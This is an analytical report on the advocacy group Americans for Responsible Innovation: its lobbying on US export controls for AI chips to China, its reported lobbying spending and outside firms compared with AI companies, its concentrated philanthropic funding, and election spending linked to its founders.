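The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by designing weaker models for the Chinese market, including the H20. BIS can tighten the limits or grant licences without a vote in Congress, so ARI had reason to lobby the administration as well as lawmakers.

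ARI started with the administration, urging the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in April 2025 to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip. MacKenzie writes in *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports* that Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth. The H20 is good at running trained models (inference), which also matters for advanced AI. The following Tuesday the Commerce Department confirmed a licence requirement, which ARI welcomed in *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s*. ARI's letter does not appear to have prompted the requirement, because Nvidia told investors that the government had informed it of the requirement on 9 April, two days before ARI sent the letter. In July the administration reversed itself and allowed H20 sales again.

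#### The GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act

ARI then turned to the GAIN AI Act, a bill that Congress could attach to the NDAA. It would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before selling advanced chips to "countries of concern", mainly those under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. Exporters would have had to certify that a shipment would not create a backlog for American buyers or reduce the production capacity available to them.

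Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) made the case in a letter to senators on 9 September, co-signed by American Compass, a conservative think tank. The main argument was that chips for China and chips for American customers use the same memory and packaging lines, so more of one means less of the other. Nvidia replied that there was no real shortage. Carson and Oren Cass of American Compass quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling investors that "Everything's sold out", and added that if chips were plentiful, Nvidia could easily serve American buyers first and still sell to China.

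That is a good answer to Nvidia's claim about supply, though certification could delay sales even when chips were plentiful. It also limits the GAIN AI Act as a security measure, because the bill by itself would no longer have held back exports to China once American demand was met.

To counter smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, so that sellers and the government could detect chips that end up in China or another restricted country. ARI's letter to senators cited reports that smugglers had taken at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China within three months.

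David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the administration feared the act would undermine its strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with recent sales deals with China. Nvidia and the White House argued that foreign developers who build on American chips stay dependent on them, and that a ban would leave the market to Chinese makers such as Huawei. Americans for Responsible Innovation countered that Chinese competitors had repeatedly obtained American trade secrets and then stopped buying.

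Another criticism, made in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, was that the bill revived the Diffusion Rule, President Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports, which Trump had rescinded in May 2025. This comparison is only partly fair, because by ARI's account the bill did not restrict sales to American allies and partners.

#### The Blackwell memo and what followed

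The Senate passed its NDAA with the GAIN AI Act on 9 October 2025, but the House version lacked it. Meanwhile, the administration was considering sales of the B30A, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. On 29 October, the day before Trump met President Xi Jinping, ARI sent the administration a memo opposing Blackwell exports to China, arguing that they would give away America's technological edge.

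The B30A would reportedly offer half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at half the price, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). A buyer could make up the difference by buying twice as many. ARI publicised the think tank's estimate that exports could shrink a 31-fold American lead in computing power to less than fourfold, or even reverse it, depending on how many chips China could buy.

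The NDAA text of 7 December omitted both preemption, which ARI had opposed, and the GAIN AI Act, which it had supported. The next day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an older chip than Blackwell but far more powerful than the H20. He excluded Blackwell chips, as ARI had asked in its memo, though many others had argued for the same thing. BIS put the H200 decision into effect on 13 January 2026, when it began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observes that the government had still not settled what its export controls were supposed to achieve.

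Supporters of tighter controls tried again with the next NDAA. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* reports that the Senate's 2026 package of amendments was to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills endorsed by ARI. The AI OVERWATCH Act would tighten limits on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict access to the specialised equipment needed to make advanced chips. Inclusion does not guarantee enactment, since negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act after it passed the full Senate in 2025.

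## Reported spending from 2024 to 2026, and who paid for it

ARI spent much more on its 2025 lobbying campaigns than on its first. Legis1 puts the total since April 2024 at $2.81 million, which probably covers spending through the end of 2025. The Legis1 article is undated but mentions a bill from March 2026, and ARI's report for the first quarter of 2026 was not due until 20 April.

Only one of the quarterly figures below, for the third quarter of 2024, comes directly from a lobbying report. The yearly totals come from secondary sources and remain unconfirmed.

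| Period | ARI's own reported total |
|---|---|
| 2024, first quarter (from 11 March) | Not found |
| 2024, second quarter | Not found |
| 2024, third quarter | $230,000 |
| 2024, fourth quarter | Not found |
| 2024, whole year | $700,000 (unconfirmed) |
| 2025, each of the four quarters | Not found |
| 2025, whole year | $2.11 million (unconfirmed) |
| 2026, first three quarters | Not found |

The two yearly totals add up to Legis1's $2.81 million, though all three figures may come from the same data. The 2024 total also fits the one confirmed quarter, which was $230,000. If all three full quarters matched it, they would total $690,000, leaving $10,000 for the three weeks in March. There is no similar check on the 2025 total.

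On these figures, ARI's reported lobbying spending tripled in a year. That somewhat overstates the growth, because the 2024 reports cover only the 296 days after registration. At the same daily rate, a full year would have cost about $866,000, making the increase about 2.4-fold. Rounding has a much smaller effect, putting the unadjusted increase between 2.9-fold and 3.1-fold.

### The outside firms

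ARI has used at least four lobbying firms. Legis1 lists the fees to date for three of them, and ARI's 2024 tax return, available on Siviq, lists that year's payments.

| Firm | Fees to date (Legis1) | Paid in 2024 (tax return) |
|---|---|---|
| Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid | $600,000 | $227,500 |
| Mindset Advocacy | $240,000 | None listed |
| Navigators Global | $140,000 | $240,000 |
| Neil Hill Global Strategies | None listed | Not yet engaged |

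The figures for Navigators conflict, since a firm cannot have earned less in total than in a single year. One possible explanation is that Navigators also did work that does not count as lobbying under the LDA. Its lobbying reports would leave out that income, while ARI may have reported the whole bill as lobbying on its tax return. Legis1 may also be wrong.

Mindset's fees probably all date from after 2024, because the payments to Kountoupes and Navigators account for all $467,500 in lobbying fees on ARI's 2024 return. ARI also paid the law firm DLA Piper $118,000 that year for "advocacy & policy" consulting, which ARI did not classify as lobbying.

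Legis1 lists Neil Hill's hiring date as 9 January 2026, seven weeks later than the hiring date on the registration form from Neil Hill Global Strategies. The form was signed on 11 March 2026, so it may be a corrected version of an earlier one.

The three firms' fees come to $980,000 on Legis1's figures, or about 35 percent of ARI's $2.81 million total. If ARI included those fees in its total, as the rules require, it spent about $1.83 million on its own staff and overheads.

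#### The $1.08 million figure for 2024

Another published total for 2024 is $1.08 million, $380,000 more than the figure in the table. Whoever calculated it most likely added the firms' income to ARI's own total, which already includes their fees. The tax return's figure for Kountoupes and Legis1's figure for Navigators add up to $367,500. Rounding on the firms' quarterly reports could easily account for the remaining $12,500.

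This assumes that ARI included the fees in its own reports, as it should have. According to its tax return, ARI's two lobbyists, Doug Calidas and Satya Thallam, earned $463,054 and $268,711 in 2024, with Thallam starting in May. If ARI paid both men evenly, they earned about $217,000 in the third quarter, slightly less than the $230,000 that ARI reported. The $230,000 could therefore cover nearly all of their pay and no fees, or part of their pay plus the fees. The tax return is compatible with either reading, because it lists the whole cost of "advocacy and lobbying" as $1,361,479. If ARI left the fees out, $1.08 million would be closer to its true spending.

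### ARI beside the companies and other groups

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, spent $3.1 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). ARI's unconfirmed figure of $2.11 million is about two-thirds of that, which is a lot for a nonprofit that had eight employees the year before.

Quarterly figures allow a wider comparison, although the periods differ. The company figures come from Axios. The smallest figure comes from a report that Sunny Gandhi filed, apparently for the AI safety group Encode, in the U.S. Senate's database (2025). The table uses each organisation's own total and adds no income reported by outside firms.

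| Organisation | Period | Reported lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Second quarter of 2026 | $5.99 million |
| Google | Second quarter of 2026 | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | Second quarter of 2026 | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | Nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | Second quarter of 2026 | $1.2 million |
| ARI | Average quarter of 2025 | About $530,000 (unconfirmed) |
| Encode (apparently) | Second quarter of 2025 | $50,000 |

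Meta spent about eleven times as much in a quarter as ARI did, and ARI spent about ten times as much as Encode. But the companies' totals cover far more than AI policy. Meta's lobbyists also worked on online child safety, privacy and energy, and OpenAI's on copyright and cloud computing, whereas ARI works mainly on AI. The gap between the companies and ARI in spending on AI policy alone must therefore be smaller than the gap in the table.

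Press totals can contain the same error as the $1.08 million figure. Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's lobbying at just over $5.1 million since 2023, including $210,000 in that first year. Subtracting Axios's $3.1 million for 2025 leaves about $1.8 million for 2024. But the newspaper also reports that Anthropic spent $180,000 in the first quarter of 2024 and increased its spending every quarter until late 2025. Its figures for the second half of 2025 leave an average of only about $410,000 a quarter for the first half, and every quarter of 2024 would have been lower. The 2024 total would then be below $1.5 million. Adding outside firms' fees to Anthropic's own total would inflate the figure in this way.

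Public Citizen counted 6,110 lobbyist hires on AI issues in 2025, treating each pairing of a lobbyist with a client as one hire. Companies and their trade groups made 5,016 of them, or 82 percent. The other 18 percent includes hires by universities, unions and advocacy groups such as ARI. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 AI lobbyists, Microsoft had 63, and the Information Technology Industry Council, ARI's partner in the 2024 campaign, had 45. The count probably exaggerates the corporate effort on AI because it treats a lobbyist who mentioned AI once the same as one who worked on nothing else.

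The companies also lobbied on different sides. According to the Washington Examiner, OpenAI and Google pushed for the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, while Anthropic opposed it. ARI, which had far less money than Anthropic, also opposed the moratorium.

### Who funds ARI

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) publishes the names of its main donors but not the amounts they gave. It lists three organisations, Inclusive Abundance Action, Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving, and individual donors including Carson, Gastfriend and their spouses. ARI takes no money from for-profit companies or from organisations outside the United States.

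Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year, $3 million general support grant to ARI as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Recipients can spend general support grants as they choose, including on lobbying.

ARI's income grew from about $500,000 in the last four months of 2023 to $5,244,469 in 2024. Its 2024 tax return, the latest available from Siviq, shows expenses of $2,592,128, of which just over half went to salaries and benefits. ARI appears to have ended the year with a surplus of $2.65 million, but donors had promised much of its income without yet paying it. On 31 December, ARI had $3.1 million in unpaid pledges and grants, about $265,000 in cash and savings, and only $30,427 in net assets free of donor restrictions.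 To lobby on the scale it did in 2025, it needed donors to pay what they had promised or give more.

ARI also owed $110,283 to its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, at the end of 2024. The Center's return lists the same sum among its assets.

#### The reported $16.8 million

Impala, a data service for fundraisers, wrongly reports that the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave ARI $16.8 million. The same profile lists ARI's total revenue as $501,700 and its largest grant as $2.9 million.

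Kindora, a similar service that lists the fund's individual grants, shows $2,948,728 going to ARI. The $16.8 million is the sum of all 29 grants listed for that year, including $6.4 million to a criminal justice group and $2.5 million to the Plant Based Foods Association. Impala's profile of ARI evidently reports the fund's total as a single grant to ARI.

The ARI grant was almost certainly made in 2024, the date given in Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. Kindora dates it to 2025, but its figures for the fund's revenue ($83.2 million) and expenses ($58.6 million) match the 2024 figures in ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. ProPublica also lists Moskovitz and Tuna among the fund's directors.

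The $2.95 million and the $3 million over two years are very probably the same grant. Accountants usually record money promised for later years at slightly less than face value, which would explain the difference. If ARI recorded the grant in 2024, as the fund seems to have done, one donor supplied about 56 percent of ARI's income that year. The public copy of ARI's return omits donors' names, so this cannot be confirmed from it.

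The Center depends on large donors too. Open Philanthropy also recommended $3 million over two years for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Center's other supporters include the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Founders Pledge. As a charity, the Center must calculate how much of its support comes from large gifts. Its 2024 return on Siviq shows that donors who each gave more than 2 percent of total support, or about $93,000, provided at least $3.42 million of its $4.63 million in contributions (74 percent). This is a minimum because the $3.42 million includes only the part of each donor's gifts above that threshold.

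### The charge that a few donors drive the lobbying

Critics of AI safety groups argue that a few rich people are behind what looks like a broad movement. According to Fortune (2025), the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented hundreds of organisations that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traces much of their money to a small circle of donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They include Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She estimates that these donors have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest source. David Sacks, the White House adviser who fought the GAIN AI Act, has made a similar charge. Open Philanthropy rejected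 the suggestion that it was promoting science-fiction visions of doom.

Nathan Leamer, who runs the industry-friendly group Build American AI, and a report by the Bull Moose Project offer a harsher version. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the New York Post's account of the report, according to which a network centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The blog calls the Post's article deceptive. Sums that large very likely include giving unrelated to AI. ARI received about 18 percent of the money in the Action Fund's 2024 list, and most of the rest went to causes such as criminal justice and reducing harm from alcohol.

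The critics have a point on the narrower question of who pays for ARI. ARI probably drew more than half of its 2024 income from one funder, and would have had to shrink considerably if that funder had withdrawn. It was also by far the largest recipient of AI-related money on the fund's 2024 list. The next largest, the Centre for the Governance of AI, received $400,000.

ARI has published a general answer that does not name any critic. It refuses corporate money to stay independent, and describes itself as "run fully independently of our donors." Refusing corporate money sets ARI apart from trade associations, but does not address this objection, which is about philanthropists. The claim of independence is hard to test from outside because donors have no need to direct a group that already shares their aims, so ARI could well take the same positions whether or not they directed it. ARI does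 name its largest known funder, which the law does not require of a 501(c)(4).

### Election money linked to the founders

ARI's own political action committee is small. A 2026 filing by ARI PAC appears to show that it began that year with $19,530.

Much more money has gone through Public First Action, a separate 501(c)(4) that Carson co-founded with Chris Stewart, a former Republican representative from Utah. It has passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. They must name their donors, but a donor who gives through Public First Action can stay anonymous. Transformer criticises this arrangement because Public First Action's priorities include making AI companies more transparent. Build American AI,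 Leamer's group, does not disclose its donors either.

The $5.5 million alone is about twice ARI's estimated lobbying spending through the end of 2025. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Public First Action also planned a $15 million project to support Republican candidates in the 2026 midterms. The project was to start with more than $7 million in advertising for politicians who favour AI rules, including Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, reports that Public First Action has spent $602,208 supporting Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. It also puts the funds of Leading the Future, a rival network that opposes strict AI regulation, at $140 million.

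Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, according to *The Influence Machine*. ARI refuses corporate money, but its president, Carson, helped to found Public First Action, which accepts it from an AI company with its own lobbyists in Washington. The two groups are legally separate, and nothing in ARI's tax return or donor list suggests that Anthropic's money reached ARI.
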